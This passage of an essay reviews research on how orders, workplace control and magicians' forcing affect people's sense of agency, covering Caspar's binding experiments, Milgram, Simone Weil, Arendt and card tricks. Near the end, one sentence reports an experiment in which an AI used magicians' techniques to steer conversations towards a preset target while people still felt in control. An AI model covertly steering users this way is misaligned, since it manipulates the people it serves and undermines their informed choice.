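When the agent lost her freedom to refuse, the commander's responsibility ratings rose by almost as much as hers fell. When the instructions were set by chance, some of that responsibility did not appear in anyone's ratings. People seem to have had a clear idea of how responsibility passes along a chain of command and to have answered accordingly. Caspar and colleagues think that commanders may report responsibility because they know they ought to feel it. It is also possible that the commanders did feel responsible, and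 that binding can't measure a feeling of responsibility for another person's action.

### Soldiers and officers

People who take orders for a living might react differently from students. In a 2020 study, Caspar and colleagues compared 39 civilian students with 38 men who had just begun officer training at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Half of each group took orders from an army captain in uniform and half from a civilian scientist. Who gave the orders made no difference to the results.

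The civilians judged gaps to be longer under orders than with free choice, as in earlier studies. The cadets' estimates were about the same in both conditions. A second study compared new cadets with 27 privates and 30 senior cadets, who had spent about five years training to be officers. Of these groups, only the senior cadets judged gaps to be longer under orders, as the civilians had.

Caspar and colleagues infer that military life reduces the sense of agency even when people act freely, and that training officers to be accountable restores it. But they converted the estimates to standard scores, subtracting each participant's average from each of their estimates and dividing by the spread of those estimates. Such a score shows only whether someone judged the gaps in one condition to be longer or shorter than their own average. A cadet's scores will be near zero in both conditions whether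 he feels equally strong or equally weak agency under orders and when he chooses. The scores therefore show that new cadets and privates distinguished less between the conditions, but not whether they felt little agency throughout.

The brain recordings don't have this problem. Senior cadets had a strong brain response to the tone in both conditions, while privates had a weak one in both, which fits the idea that officers stay more engaged with what they do. The groups also differed in education, though, and Caspar and colleagues acknowledge that comparing different people at one time can't show that training changed anyone. They also checked whether the academy loses recruits with a weak sense of agency, but the cadets who stayed seemed to have a weaker one than those who left.

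A later brain-imaging study, *Neural correlates of the sense of agency* (2025), found weaker binding under orders than with free choice, whether participants acted as agents or as commanders. It found no difference between soldiers and civilians after correcting for multiple comparisons. AlphaGalileo's *Do we feel less moral responsibility when following orders?* gives the sample as only 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

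### When agency survives an order

People vary a good deal in how much orders affect them. Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021), in *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, scanned 25 people as they gave shocks to a partner in the next room, whose hand they could see on a screen. Before each trial, a recorded voice that seemed to come over an intercom said "Give a shock", "Don't give a shock" or "You can decide".

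On average, orders did not change binding in the scanner, although participants reported far less responsibility under orders. Their partners, who did the task outside the scanner, showed weaker binding under orders, but only by 16 milliseconds.

Caspar and colleagues found that people whose binding held up under orders tended to have more activity while obeying in the medial frontal gyrus, near areas involved in choosing actions. The same was true of people whose feeling of responsibility held up. Other studies link this region to conflict between competing plans, so Caspar and colleagues suggest that some participants were still trying to decide for themselves as they obeyed.

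The study's sample of 25 people is small for linking differences in brain activity to differences in feeling. The scans also can't show what mental process the extra activity reflects. Someone who objects to an order and someone who keeps checking that they heard it correctly might both show it. Hardly anyone disobeyed, so the study doesn't show that people with more of this activity are better at refusing.

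### Do the results hold up?

In the first 2016 experiment, the free-choice condition always came before the ordered one, so tiredness alone might have changed how people estimated time. The women also took turns being each other's victims, and the experimenter who gave the orders knew what the study was meant to show.

Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024), in *Obedience induces agentic shifts*, removed these features. They ran the money version in an online meeting, with recorded instructions and no experimenter present. Half the participants started with free choices and half with orders, and all took money from a supposed participant who never took any back. Participants still judged the gap to be longer under orders (370 milliseconds) than under free choice (348), whichever condition came first. Akyüz and colleagues didn't ask whether participants believed the other person was real, and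 some may not have.

In *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 27 participants in China either chose whether to shock a stranger or followed orders given by a red frame on the screen. A pleasant or unpleasant sound followed each keypress. Orders had no overall effect on binding or on the N1, though people judged the gap between keypress and sound to be longer under orders when the sound was unpleasant. Participants also reported less control when they followed orders, at 3.8 on a seven-point scale against 5.1. This design comes closest to including a sanction, since refusing an order ended the experiment, but that is much milder than being threatened with a gun.

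The table shows how much longer the gap seemed under orders than with free choice in each experiment.

| Experiment | Who gave the orders | People | Difference (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar and colleagues, 2016, first | Experimenter standing beside the agent | 58 | 67 |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2016, second | Experimenter standing beside the agent | 20 | 59 |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2018, first | Another participant standing beside the agent | 35 | 50 |
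| Caspar and colleagues, 2018, second | Another participant, through a screen | 31 | 41 |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2021, outside the scanner | Recorded voice | 25 | 16 |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2021, in the scanner | Recorded voice | 25 | −1 |
| Akyüz and colleagues, 2024 | Recorded voice, online | 42 | 21 |
| Niu and colleagues, 2023 | Red frame on a screen | 27 | 11 |

The difference shrinks as the person giving the orders gets further away. To explain the result in the scanner, Caspar and colleagues suggest that people may feel an order more strongly when somebody is standing over them. But an experimenter standing beside participants may also influence their answers unintentionally, which a recording can't do. Small early studies also often overestimate effects. The experiments differ in many other ways, so the table isn't enough to choose between these explanations.

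The reports are much more consistent. In every study that collected them, people said they felt far less responsible, less in control or less autonomous under orders. Participants in Akyüz and colleagues' study rated their autonomy at 6.0 when they chose and 2.5 when they obeyed. Those who received orders first felt less autonomous even when choosing freely than those who chose first. People may answer this way partly because it seems sensible, but it would be odd to dismiss their accounts of their own experience in favour of a timing difference of 20 milliseconds. Binding itself doesn't always appear, and *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* reports a virtual-reality experiment that found none.

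### What does an order change?

An order takes away the agent's choice of which key to press, makes her wait to find out which key it will be, and gives the act an obvious cause outside her. Any of these might make her feel less like the author of what she does, and most of the experiments change all three at once.

The best-supported explanation is the loss of choice. In the first 2016 experiment, agents who could press only the space bar, whenever they chose, judged the gap to be longer than agents who could choose between two keys. Nobody gave them orders from trial to trial, and they knew which key they would press. In the second experiment, the control task also offered two keys, and the estimates no longer differed significantly from those for free choices. Zeynep Barlas and Sukhvinder Obhi had found in 2013 that binding grows with the number of actions a person can choose from.

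People also seem to feel responsible when they obey orders they could refuse. In *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms*, Le and Caspar (2026) gave participants only orders and no money for obeying, and told them to listen to each order and then decide which button to press. Participants obeyed about three-quarters of the time, yet rated their responsibility at 71 out of 100, about twice what agents in the earlier studies reported under orders. This comparison is rough because the studies differ in their participants and procedures.

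In the 2018 experiment, an instruction appeared on a screen before every keypress in all conditions, so the mere presence of an instruction can't explain why agents who had to obey judged the gap to be longer. When agents were free to ignore the instruction, their estimates didn't differ reliably between trials on which they followed it and trials on which they went against it. These results count against only part of the rival-cause explanation. An order that an agent must follow is a more obvious rival cause, in Wegner's sense, than an instruction she may ignore, and it may look like the cause precisely because she has no choice.

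A better test would always let participants choose freely and vary only whether something else also seemed to cause the action. For example, after a participant had chosen, the experimenter could announce the same choice a moment before the keypress, as if ordering it. If the participant felt less agency, the apparent order would have to be the explanation, since she had already made up her mind.

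None of these studies tests whether it matters that agents don't know their next order. The random instructions in the 2018 experiment changed only how well the commander could predict the order. The agent had to wait for the screen either way, and her estimates were almost identical, at 413 and 411 milliseconds. To test this, researchers could give some agents a printed list of all sixty orders before they start, and give others the same orders one at a time. Neither group would have a choice, but only the second, like the clerk, would not know what they would be doing next.

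The existing results fit poorly with the ignorance account. A free agent can choose her next key before the trial begins, and can even plan to press the same key all afternoon, whereas an agent under orders can't know which key she will press until she hears the order. The agent under orders therefore knows less about her own next act, yet she reports feeling less autonomous.

Orders may also make acting easier. In the 2021 study, participants in the scanner took an average of 1.06 seconds to respond under orders and 1.28 seconds when they chose for themselves. In the experiments with briefly flashed arrows, people felt more control when a key was easier to select. If ease were all that mattered, people should have felt more agency under orders.

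### Refusing

Participants in these experiments could usually press the wrong key, and some did. For a whole block, one person in the 2021 study pressed the opposite key to the one ordered. This raises the question of whether refusing an order restores the sense of agency.

Le and Caspar found that people underestimated the gap by an average of 108 milliseconds when they refused to give a shock and 77 milliseconds when they obeyed an order to give one. This suggests that people feel more agency when they resist an order. But participants underestimated the gap by 100 milliseconds when they obeyed an order not to give a shock, which was not significantly different from when they refused. So the difference may have more to do with hurting someone than with obeying.

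*Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study of soldiers and civilians, reports the opposite result. People underestimated the gap by 52 milliseconds when they obeyed and by only 5 when they disobeyed, and officer cadets showed the difference most clearly. Refusing an order may feel strange rather than liberating to someone trained to follow orders. However, people refuse far fewer orders than they obey, so the estimates for refusals are less reliable.

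Le and Caspar also found that people who felt more responsible refused more often, although the link was weak. Feeling responsible might help people resist orders. But participants rated their responsibility after all 96 trials, so refusing often may instead have shown them that the choice was theirs.

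## What makes people feel like cogs in a machine?

The volunteers in these experiments took orders for about an hour, but employees of a large organisation may take orders for decades, often from planners they never meet, and nobody needs to stand beside them. Some of them, perhaps including the clerk in the benefits office, say they feel like cogs, parts that turn only because the part next to them turns.

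### Work that belongs to somebody else

Karl Marx tried to explain the feeling in notebooks that he left unpublished. In the *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844* he argues that people who work for wages become strangers to four things:

- the product, because it belongs to the employer, who grows richer and more powerful the more they make
- the work itself, because they do it only to earn a living and feel at home only when they are not working
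- their human nature, because people, unlike animals, can make things freely and without immediate need, and wage workers use this ability merely to stay alive
- other people, because work that does not belong to the worker must belong to somebody else, whom the worker then faces as a master.

Marx calls such labour the loss of the worker's self and says it is "not his own, but someone else's". He argues that workers could not find the product alien unless making it had already been alien, since the product only sums up the making. This doesn't follow, because a pastry cook may enjoy every minute of decorating a cake that belongs to the shop. Marx also points out that people avoid such work as soon as nothing compels them to do it, but this doesn't show that the work is alien, since people also avoid washing their own dishes.

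*Human Being, Working Body, Working Day* (Tilleczek, 2024) introduces a 1937 talk in which the French philosopher Simone Weil suggests that Marx and other theorists had so little to say about how factories organise work because none of them had ever been a cog in one. Weil herself took a year's leave from teaching and, in December 1934, started on the presses at the Alsthom electrical works in Paris. She later worked a milling machine at Renault. Her journal, letters and essays about factory life were published after her death as *La Condition ouvrière* (1951).

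In a letter to a friend, Weil names speed and orders as the two causes of what she calls slavery. A worker has to repeat a few movements faster than she can think, so she can't even daydream. Once she clocks in, a foreman may give her any order at any time, and she has to obey in silence. Weil had expected this to make her rebellious, but it made her docile. She came to feel that waiting for orders and carrying them out was all she had ever done or would ever do.

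She often didn't know what she was making either. She compared the workers to children whose mother keeps them quiet by giving them beads to thread and promising them sweets. When she complained about this to Mimi, a colleague, Mimi answered that the bosses took them for machines and that other people were there to think for them.

One of Weil's jobs at Alsthom was different. She had to put about thirty large copper coils into a furnace, wait a few minutes, and hook them out red-hot before they began to melt. The flames blew into her face and burned her arms. After an hour and a half on the first day, the heat and pain made her lose control of her movements, and she couldn't lower the furnace door. A boilermaker rushed over and did it for her. Yet she wrote that she would go back at once if she could. She knew the coils were for trams and the metro. A welder opposite gave her a sad smile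 whenever she winced, and the foremen hardly ever came to that corner of the workshop.

Weil briefly lost actual control of her arms at the furnace but felt at home in the work, while at the presses she controlled her movements but felt like a thing at someone else's disposal. The company owned the product in both cases, so Marx's first point can't explain the difference. The furnace paid about twice as much, and Weil grants that this might explain some of it, but she thinks the kind of effort mattered more. At the furnace she was winning a struggle against the material and against herself.

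Weil is only one witness, and an unusual one, since she was clumsy, had severe headaches and could leave whenever she wanted. After a shift that had filled her with rage, she was surprised to find other women chatting in the cloakroom. A woman on an assembly line told her that after a few years, or even one, you stopped suffering, though you still felt dazed. Weil saw this as the last stage of degradation. It may also mean that many people get used to such work and seldom think about whose it is.

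### An instrument of another person's wishes

Milgram, the Yale psychologist who ran the obedience studies, thought people could come to feel like somebody else's tool within an hour. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963), forty men came to the laboratory for what they believed was a study of memory.

1. Each man read word pairs to a "learner" in the next room, who was really an actor.
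2. After every wrong answer he had to give the learner an electric shock, going up one switch each time. The thirty switches ran from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, but almost all the men believed in them.
3. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall. After 315 volts he fell silent.
4. If the man hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on, using up to four fixed phrases. The last was "You have no other choice, you must go on."
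5. If he still refused, the session ended.

The men knew they could keep their $4.50 whatever happened, so refusing would only have embarrassed them. Twenty-six of the forty went all the way to 450 volts. Psychology students who read a description of the experiment had expected about one person in a hundred to do so.

Milgram ran 23 versions in all. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, give the counts, some of which appear below.

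| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, pounding on the wall | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the next room, crying out | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Volunteer has to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the room, giving a telephone number | 9 of 40 |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
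| Volunteer only reads out the words and someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Volunteer chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

People obeyed less the closer the victim was, and much less after the experimenter had left. The groups were small and Milgram tested them at different times, so small differences between rows mean little. But the psychologist Tomasz Grzyb later varied the distances within a single experiment, and Medical Xpress (2024) reports that people obeyed more when they were close to the authority.

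Milgram called the state of mind behind these results the agentic state. The name is confusing, because "agent" here means someone who acts on another person's behalf. In *The Perils of Obedience*, he writes that an obedient person comes to see himself as "the instrument for carrying out another person's wishes". Such a person feels responsible to the experimenter for doing the job properly, but not for what the job does to the victim. Milgram thought that people feel responsible for an act only if they sense that it came from themselves, and his volunteers felt that the shocks came from the experimenter. Many said that they wouldn't have given the shocks if it had been up to them. They were probably right, since volunteers who could choose the voltage gave less than 60 volts on average.

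One volunteer, whom Milgram calls Fred Prozi, protested that he wasn't going to kill the man in there. He asked who would take responsibility, and went on when the experimenter accepted it. Later he checked again ("You accept all responsibility?") and continued to 450 volts. Gretchen Brandt, a medical technician who had as much actual control as Prozi, went up to 210 volts. When the experimenter told her that she had no other choice, she answered that she thought they were there of their own free will, and stopped.

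The agentic state explains Prozi's questions better than it explains his distress. Someone who had handed over responsibility would have no reason to suffer, but Milgram saw volunteers sweat, tremble, and dig their nails into their flesh, and 14 of the first 40 had fits of nervous laughter. These people seem to have felt clearly that they were the ones giving the shocks. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* notes that Milgram settled on the agentic state only in his 1974 book, about ten years after his first reports, and that his explanation has become less and less convincing.

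### Obeying or joining in?

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think Milgram's volunteers were not passive. *Shock Treatment* sets out their account, in which a volunteer hears two voices, the experimenter's and the learner's. He stops if he identifies with the learner as an ordinary member of the public like himself, and continues if he identifies with science and with the experimenter as its representative. Haslam and Reicher call people who continue for this reason "engaged followers".

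To test whether volunteers obeyed because they identified with the experimenter, researchers gave present-day judges Milgram's descriptions of the different versions of his obedience experiment and asked how far each version would lead volunteers to identify with the experimenter. The higher the judges' estimates for a version, the more volunteers had obeyed in it. This evidence is indirect, because Milgram never measured identification and the judges were guessing about people they had never met.

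*Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* (2012) also describes a mock prison that Haslam and Reicher ran with the BBC. They randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners, and the men did not automatically take on their roles. The men acted as a group only when they identified with it, and once the prisoners did, they successfully challenged the guards.

Critics have found cases that don't fit the theory that people obey because they identify with the experimenter and his science. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) points to the version of Milgram's experiment in which the learner mentions a heart condition. Experts judged that volunteers would identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet this version produced one of the highest rates of obedience. In another experiment, people obeyed just as often when they thought they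 were helping with a commercial marketing test. That counts against the idea that people obey out of a special devotion to science, although they may also identify with a company or with whoever seems to be in charge.

The two accounts imply different things about how it felt to give the shocks. If Milgram is right, the volunteer felt that the experimenter was acting through him, whereas if Haslam and Reicher are right, he felt more like a campaigner who delivers leaflets for her party. Other people wrote the leaflets and planned her route, but she wouldn't say that delivering them had nothing to do with her. Bruno Batta, a welder, forced the learner's hand onto the shock plate up to 450 volts, then told the experimenter how honoured he was to have helped. Milgram presents him as an example of obedience, but he sounds more like the campaigner.

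The Yale archive holds comments that volunteers sent in after Milgram's study. *'Happy to have been of service'* (Haslam, Reicher and colleagues, 2015) describes how pleased the volunteers were to have taken part as the most striking thing about these comments. But the volunteers wrote them well after Milgram had told them what the experiment was really about, as the British Psychological Society points out in its account of a later study. That study, by Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz, used interviews from immediately after the sessions. In those interviews, relatively few volunteers said they had acted out of commitment to the experimenter's project. Many said they had trusted him not to let them do serious harm.

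Haslam and Reicher, in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, reply that this supports their view, presumably because people trust those they identify with. But a volunteer who thought the learner was in pain but not in danger may have felt fully the author of an act he considered nasty but harmless. We can't tell from answers about happiness or trust whether pressing the switches felt like his own doing. Later tests have the same limit, since *Engaged followership and toxic science* examines how willing people are to follow harmful instructions, not how it feels to follow them.

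People in the Caspar experiments reported much less responsibility when they acted under orders, as Milgram would expect. However, they were earning a few pence, not serving a cause they believed in. To test whether such a cause makes a difference, an experimenter could give everyone the same orders, persuade half of them that the research would save lives, and ask both groups how far they considered the act their own.

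The indifferent clerk is not an engaged follower, because she doesn't care what the benefits office is for. Someone who joined the office to help poor families might carry out the same instructions for years and feel like a cog only once she stopped believing in it.

### Why did you become a cog?

At his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, presented himself as a minor figure who had followed orders. The philosopher Hannah Arendt reported on the trial and returned to this defence in a 1964 talk, *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*. She accepts that a political scientist may describe officials as cogs, since a bureaucracy must be able to replace any of them without changing. But she argues that a court tries a person, not a system, so it has to ask a defendant who says he was a cog why he became one and why he remained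 one.

In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) Arendt compares the defence of having been only a cog to that of a criminal who points to the crime statistics and says that somebody was bound to do it. Even if that is true, he is the one who did it. She also thought that "obedience" was the wrong word for what adults do in politics, because an adult who follows a government's orders, unlike a child who obeys, is supporting it. No government could last if enough people stopped giving that support.

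Milgram thought his results supported Arendt's picture of Eichmann as an uninspired bureaucrat, but her view of obedience is closer to Haslam and Reicher's.

The clerk could explain why she became a cog and why she still is one. She needed a job, the office was near her flat, and after eleven years she has a decent pension to look forward to. These are her own reasons, and she may feel that no single refusal is hers while still recognising that she chose to stay. It is fair to ask people why they are cogs only if they could have left. Some of Weil's colleagues had children and a sick husband to feed, and hundreds of unemployed people would have gladly taken their places, whereas Eichmann had no comparable excuse.

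### Sharing a task, or handing part of it over

Milgram's volunteers obeyed most often when somebody else gave the shocks, and they said afterwards that that person was responsible. But people also feel less control over something they did themselves when someone else could have done it instead. In an experiment that Frederike Beyer and colleagues published in 2017, participants had to stop a marble from rolling off a sloping bar. They lost points for stopping it and more points for letting it fall. In some rounds they played alone, and in others a second player could have stopped the marble instead. They reported less control over their losses in the shared rounds, even when they had obviously stopped the marble themselves. In those rounds, their brains also responded less strongly when they learned how many points they had lost.

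Participants in this experiment had a choice and received no orders. Perhaps they felt less control because they also had to guess what the other player would do, which made it harder to decide. This explanation can't apply to the clerk, because the instruction leaves her nothing to decide.

Machines can take over parts of a task too. Bruno Berberian and colleagues (2012) had people supervise a simulated flight with different autopilot settings. The more the autopilot did, the weaker the temporal binding between people's actions and the results, and the less control they said they had. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes another 2012 experiment, in which a little help from a computer left people's sense of agency intact, but a lot of help reduced it, even when it got them what they wanted.

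Didion and colleagues studied people who give instructions to a computer. In their main experiment, 50 people played an online game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose ten points. The player pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and the ghost moved that way. In some rounds the player chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others the player pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

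After Didion and colleagues adjusted for the actual length of the gaps, players' estimates of the gap between keypress and voice were about 74 milliseconds shorter than their estimates of the gap between voice and movement. Whether players had chosen the direction made no clear difference. An earlier experiment, in which 35 people moved a plain square, gave similar results. Didion and colleagues conclude that people feel agency over the computer's first response but not over the final outcome. However, only the first gap began with the player's own movement, the keypress, and moving may be enough to shorten such estimates.

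The players' ratings are easier to interpret. Players mostly said they had caused the ghost to move when they had chosen the direction, but not when the computer had chosen it, although they had pressed a key every time. In this game, the clerk would be like the synthetic voice, which says "left" when somebody else has pressed "left".

Employers now use software for some of the supervising that foremen did in Weil's day. *The Discreet Wearing out of Souls at Work* (Bourgault, 2023) describes social workers in the United States who lost pay for time spent talking to distressed patients, because they weren't typing. Some hospitals ask nurses to wear wristbands that record their steps. Workers under this kind of surveillance have reported humiliation, numbness and exhaustion.

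These complaints don't measure the sense of agency, and monitoring someone is different from giving her orders. The social worker still decides what to say to her patient. But when her employer pays only for typing, it replaces her goal with its own, and she has to choose between attending to the patient and being paid.

### What the cog lacks

People who feel like cogs usually didn't choose the goal of their work, can't see what it achieves, and know that almost anyone could replace them. The table compares some of the people in this section on these points.

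| | Chose the goal? | Saw what the work achieved? | Hard to replace? | Felt like a cog? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weil at the presses** | No | Rarely | No | Yes |
| **Weil at the furnace** | No | Yes | No | No |
| **The storekeeper at Alsthom** | Partly | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |
| **Prozi** | No | He heard the cries | No | Partly |
| **The clerk** | No | Hardly | No | Yes |

The storekeeper handed out the tools listed on each order, which anyone could have done. But he sometimes changed an order so that two operations did the work of three. Weil thought he had the security of a man who knows his value and whom nobody would dare to bother.

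The furnace is the surprising case, because Weil had neither chosen the job nor become good at it. But she could see the result of her work, and the task needed all her attention. Prozi's case suggests that seeing the result isn't enough when the result is terrible. Seeing it does give people a reason to stop, which may be why fewer volunteers obeyed when the learner was in the room. Milgram thought that modern societies remove this reason by dividing up the work. Eichmann felt sick when he visited the camps, but his job was paperwork at a desk, while the man who released the gas could say that his superiors had made the decision.

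Weil observes that people naturally stop for an instant to take in what they have finished. When she worked on a machine, she had to cut out that instant to keep up the pace, so nothing ever seemed finished. In a late essay, which Church Life Journal published in English as *The First Condition for Dignified Work*, she says that any life resembles slavery if people are in the same situation after twenty years of effort as on the first day. Likewise, the clerk's next file opens as soon as she clicks. Her employers could easily test whether this matters by leaving her instructions unchanged and showing her, after each decision, the letter that the claimant will receive.

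Being easy to replace reduces a person's actual control over outcomes. The clerk controls which button she clicks, but if she approves a claim against instructions, a supervisor will probably reverse it, and if she resigns, someone else will refuse the next claim. Her intentions hardly affect what happens to the claimants. Ouija players move the pointer even though they feel that they don't, but a clerk who feels that she makes no difference may be right. Still, she may underestimate what a refusal to cooperate can do. When two other "teachers" in Milgram's experiment refused to continue, nearly all the volunteers also stopped before the end.

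### Waiting for the next order

At her machine, Weil knew exactly what her hands would do in the next second but not what she would be doing that afternoon. She worked on one batch of parts until the foreman brought another, and stayed at one machine until he sent her to a different one. She wrote that she feared the orders, and that the fear left her only on Saturday afternoons and Sunday mornings.

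Weil knew as little about her next task as the clerk does, and this didn't make her feel free. Bourgault stresses that Weil minded the arbitrariness of the directions and never knowing when one would come, rather than having to follow directions at all.

Not knowing what comes next doesn't make someone a cog either. A nurse in an emergency department can't say whether her next patient will have a broken wrist or a heart attack, but once she finds out, she works out what to do. Weil also didn't know what her next task would be, but somebody else had already worked out how she would do it, down to the number of pieces per hour.

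Knowing the plan might therefore make workers feel less like cogs, but it would not give them a say in it. A bus driver with a printed timetable knows in March where he will be at ten past four on a Tuesday in May, and he can prepare for it, which Weil never could. Yet he has no more say in the timetable than she had in her orders. Weil wanted factories to place different machines side by side, with assembly next to them, so that everyone could see how the parts fitted together. The workers would then have understood what their orders were for, but they would still have had to wait for them.

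## When do people feel free although someone else has steered the choice?

The clerk in the benefits office can read on her screen that somebody else has made the decision, but a spectator who takes a card from a magician usually sees no sign of this. In a technique called forcing, the magician makes one card likely or certain beforehand, and the spectator still feels that he chose freely.

Some magicians' forces work on the choice itself. In the classic force, the magician times her handling of the deck so that the target card reaches the spectator's fingers just as he picks. *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose* tested this during a real magic performance, and it worked 45% of the time. In another force, the magician riffles through the deck and lets one card show slightly longer than the rest. When the psychologist Jay Olson and others tried this, 98% of people chose that card. In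 both studies, people who took the forced card still said they had chosen freely.

### A card within easy reach

Position alone can steer a choice. Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, laid four cards face down in a row in a university café and asked people to push one towards the experimenter. The third card from the left is the easiest to reach with the right hand. Chance alone would lead a quarter of people to take it, but 55 of the first hundred did, and 48 of the second. Those who took it underestimated how common their choice was, guessing that about 40% of people would have done the same. They also felt as free as those who took another card.

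This last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Everybody faced the same row, so the people who took another card had felt the same pull and gone against it. A better comparison group would choose from cards laid in an arc, all equally far from the hand.

### A cut that makes no difference

Other forces leave the choice alone and make it irrelevant. The Criss-Cross force goes like this:

1. The magician puts the card she wants on top of the deck.
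2. The spectator lifts off as many cards as he likes and puts them on the table.
3. The magician lays the rest of the deck crosswise on top of his pile.
4. A moment later she lifts the upper pile off again, points at the card beneath it and tells him to take the card he cut to. It is the card that was on top all along.

Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *The apparent action causation*, gave 30 people the forced card. Another 30 got the card they had actually cut to, because the experimenter crossed the piles the other way round. Only two people in the forced group realised that their cut had made no difference. The two groups reported about the same control over which card they got, averaging 47 out of 100. The data were 3.8 times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did.

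A rating of 47 does not reflect a strong feeling of control. The trick mainly shows that people can't tell a cut that matters from one that doesn't, rather than creating a feeling of control. When the experimenter asked about their low ratings, people often said that she had told them which card to take, or that they couldn't see its face. So they gave lower ratings because of a small instruction they had noticed, and missed the trick that had taken away their control.

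Pailhès and Kuhn then numbered the backs of the cards, so that anyone could see that the "chosen" card had started on top. Five out of 30 people noticed, compared with 14 out of 30 when the piles were not crossed. Those who noticed felt less control over the card, which they had in fact not controlled. There was no good evidence that they felt less free to cut the deck where they liked, and they had in fact been free to do so.

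In a third trick, equivoque, the magician decides afterwards what the spectator's choice meant. She puts down four cards and asks him to touch two. If the target is among them, she keeps those two, and if it isn't, she takes them away. Then she asks him to touch one of the remaining two and does the same. She never says whether touching a card means keeping it. Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn (2021) tried this on 97 people in *The Magician's Choice*, and nobody worked it out. On average they rated their freedom at 80 out of 100 and the impact of their choices at 53. Another 50 people saw the trick three times in a row and didn't work it out either, though they felt a little less free each time.

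The high freedom ratings in these two tricks are mostly correct. People rated how free they felt to cut the deck or touch the cards, and they could cut or touch wherever they liked. They were mistaken about the effects of where they cut or touched.

### Authorship binding

Toida's September 2026 paper on forcing uses these tricks to separate two ties. Temporal binding concerns the tie between an act and its effect ("my keypress made that tone"). What Toida calls authorship binding concerns the tie between a choice and the person who takes it to be theirs ("that choice came from me"). The term doesn't refer to any shortening of felt time. The paper is theoretical, with no new data and no new way of measuring authorship.

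Toida classifies forces by where the magician intervenes. In the position force, she influences the choice before the spectator makes it. In the Criss-Cross force, she manipulates the link between the spectator's act and its result, and in equivoque, she manipulates what the act counts as. In each case the spectator really does something himself, which makes the rest more believable. Toida thinks the mind-reading effect depends on this, since a spectator who felt pushed towards a card would not find it remarkable that the magician knew which one he had.

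Pailhès and colleagues found some evidence for this. After the third round of equivoque, people who felt their choices had more impact were also more surprised when the experimenter's written prediction came true (a correlation of 0.31). But in their next experiment, they found no such link among the people on whom they used equivoque.

Toida's proposal can also be tested. It would be wrong if equal amounts of steering always reduced people's sense of having made the choice by the same amount, whatever the technique. So far the evidence is thin. Toida accepts that outcome forces such as the Criss-Cross provide little evidence about who made the choice, because the spectator did choose where to cut. The main remaining evidence comes from the position force, but Pailhès and Kuhn asked people how free and in control they felt, not whether the choice had come from them. Toida also cites a 2026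 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which an AI used magicians' techniques to steer a conversation towards a preset target, and people still reported fairly high agency.

### I Spy

In 1999, Wegner and Wheatley tried to make people feel that they had willed an act that somebody else had performed. Each of 51 students sat across a table from a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. Both put their fingers on a small board mounted on a computer mouse and slowly moved a cursor around a picture of about fifty toys from the children's book *I Spy*. About every half minute, music in the headphones was their signal to stop. The student also heard words, supposedly as a distraction.

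On four trials the partner steered the cursor to an object, such as a swan, and stopped it there. The student heard the object's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. Students then marked each stop on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0) to "I intended to make the stop" (100).

The students rated the forced stops at 52 on average, and the stops their partner left to them at 56. For the forced stops, ratings were highest, up to about 65, when the word came a second or a few seconds beforehand, and lower when it came half a minute early or a second late. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that a thought arriving just before an event can make people feel that they willed it. On the unforced trials, hearing a word did not draw the students towards the object.

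The results are uncertain because the partner often failed to bring the cursor to the right place. Each timing has only 27 to 40 usable answers, and only eight students have usable answers for all four. The music was also a cue to stop, so the students did intend to stop, though not on the swan.

Reimer (2020), in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, raises a deeper objection about what the ratings measured. Two people were pushing one board and adjusting to each other, so a student couldn't tell who had contributed how much. When asked how far they had intended a stop, students may have estimated their share of the pushing, not whether a thought had caused the movement. That would explain why the ratings of forced and free stops were nearly the same.

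Uncertainty about who was pushing doesn't by itself explain why the timing of the word mattered. But students said afterwards that they had often looked for the objects they heard named. A student who had just been looking for the swan and was unsure who moved the cursor had some reason to think it was partly their doing. Wegner describes this kind of inference, but here the student did take part in the act.

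### The wrong face and the lucky ticket

Magicians can also switch the result after the choice. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. On some trials the experimenter secretly swapped the pictures and asked why they had chosen the face they were now looking at. People noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of these trials, and many gave reasons for preferring the face they had turned down, an effect the researchers called choice blindness.

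Researchers have repeated the effect many times, but how often people notice varies a great deal:

- In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, people in Singapore, working on a computer, noticed 16.9% of the switches at once. They came to like the face they had supposedly chosen a little more, but only for a matter of minutes.
- In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people noticed 34% of switches between neutral faces and 18% of switches between sad ones, counting those they mentioned only later.
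- In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, where the switch altered people's own ratings, they noticed 40.5%.
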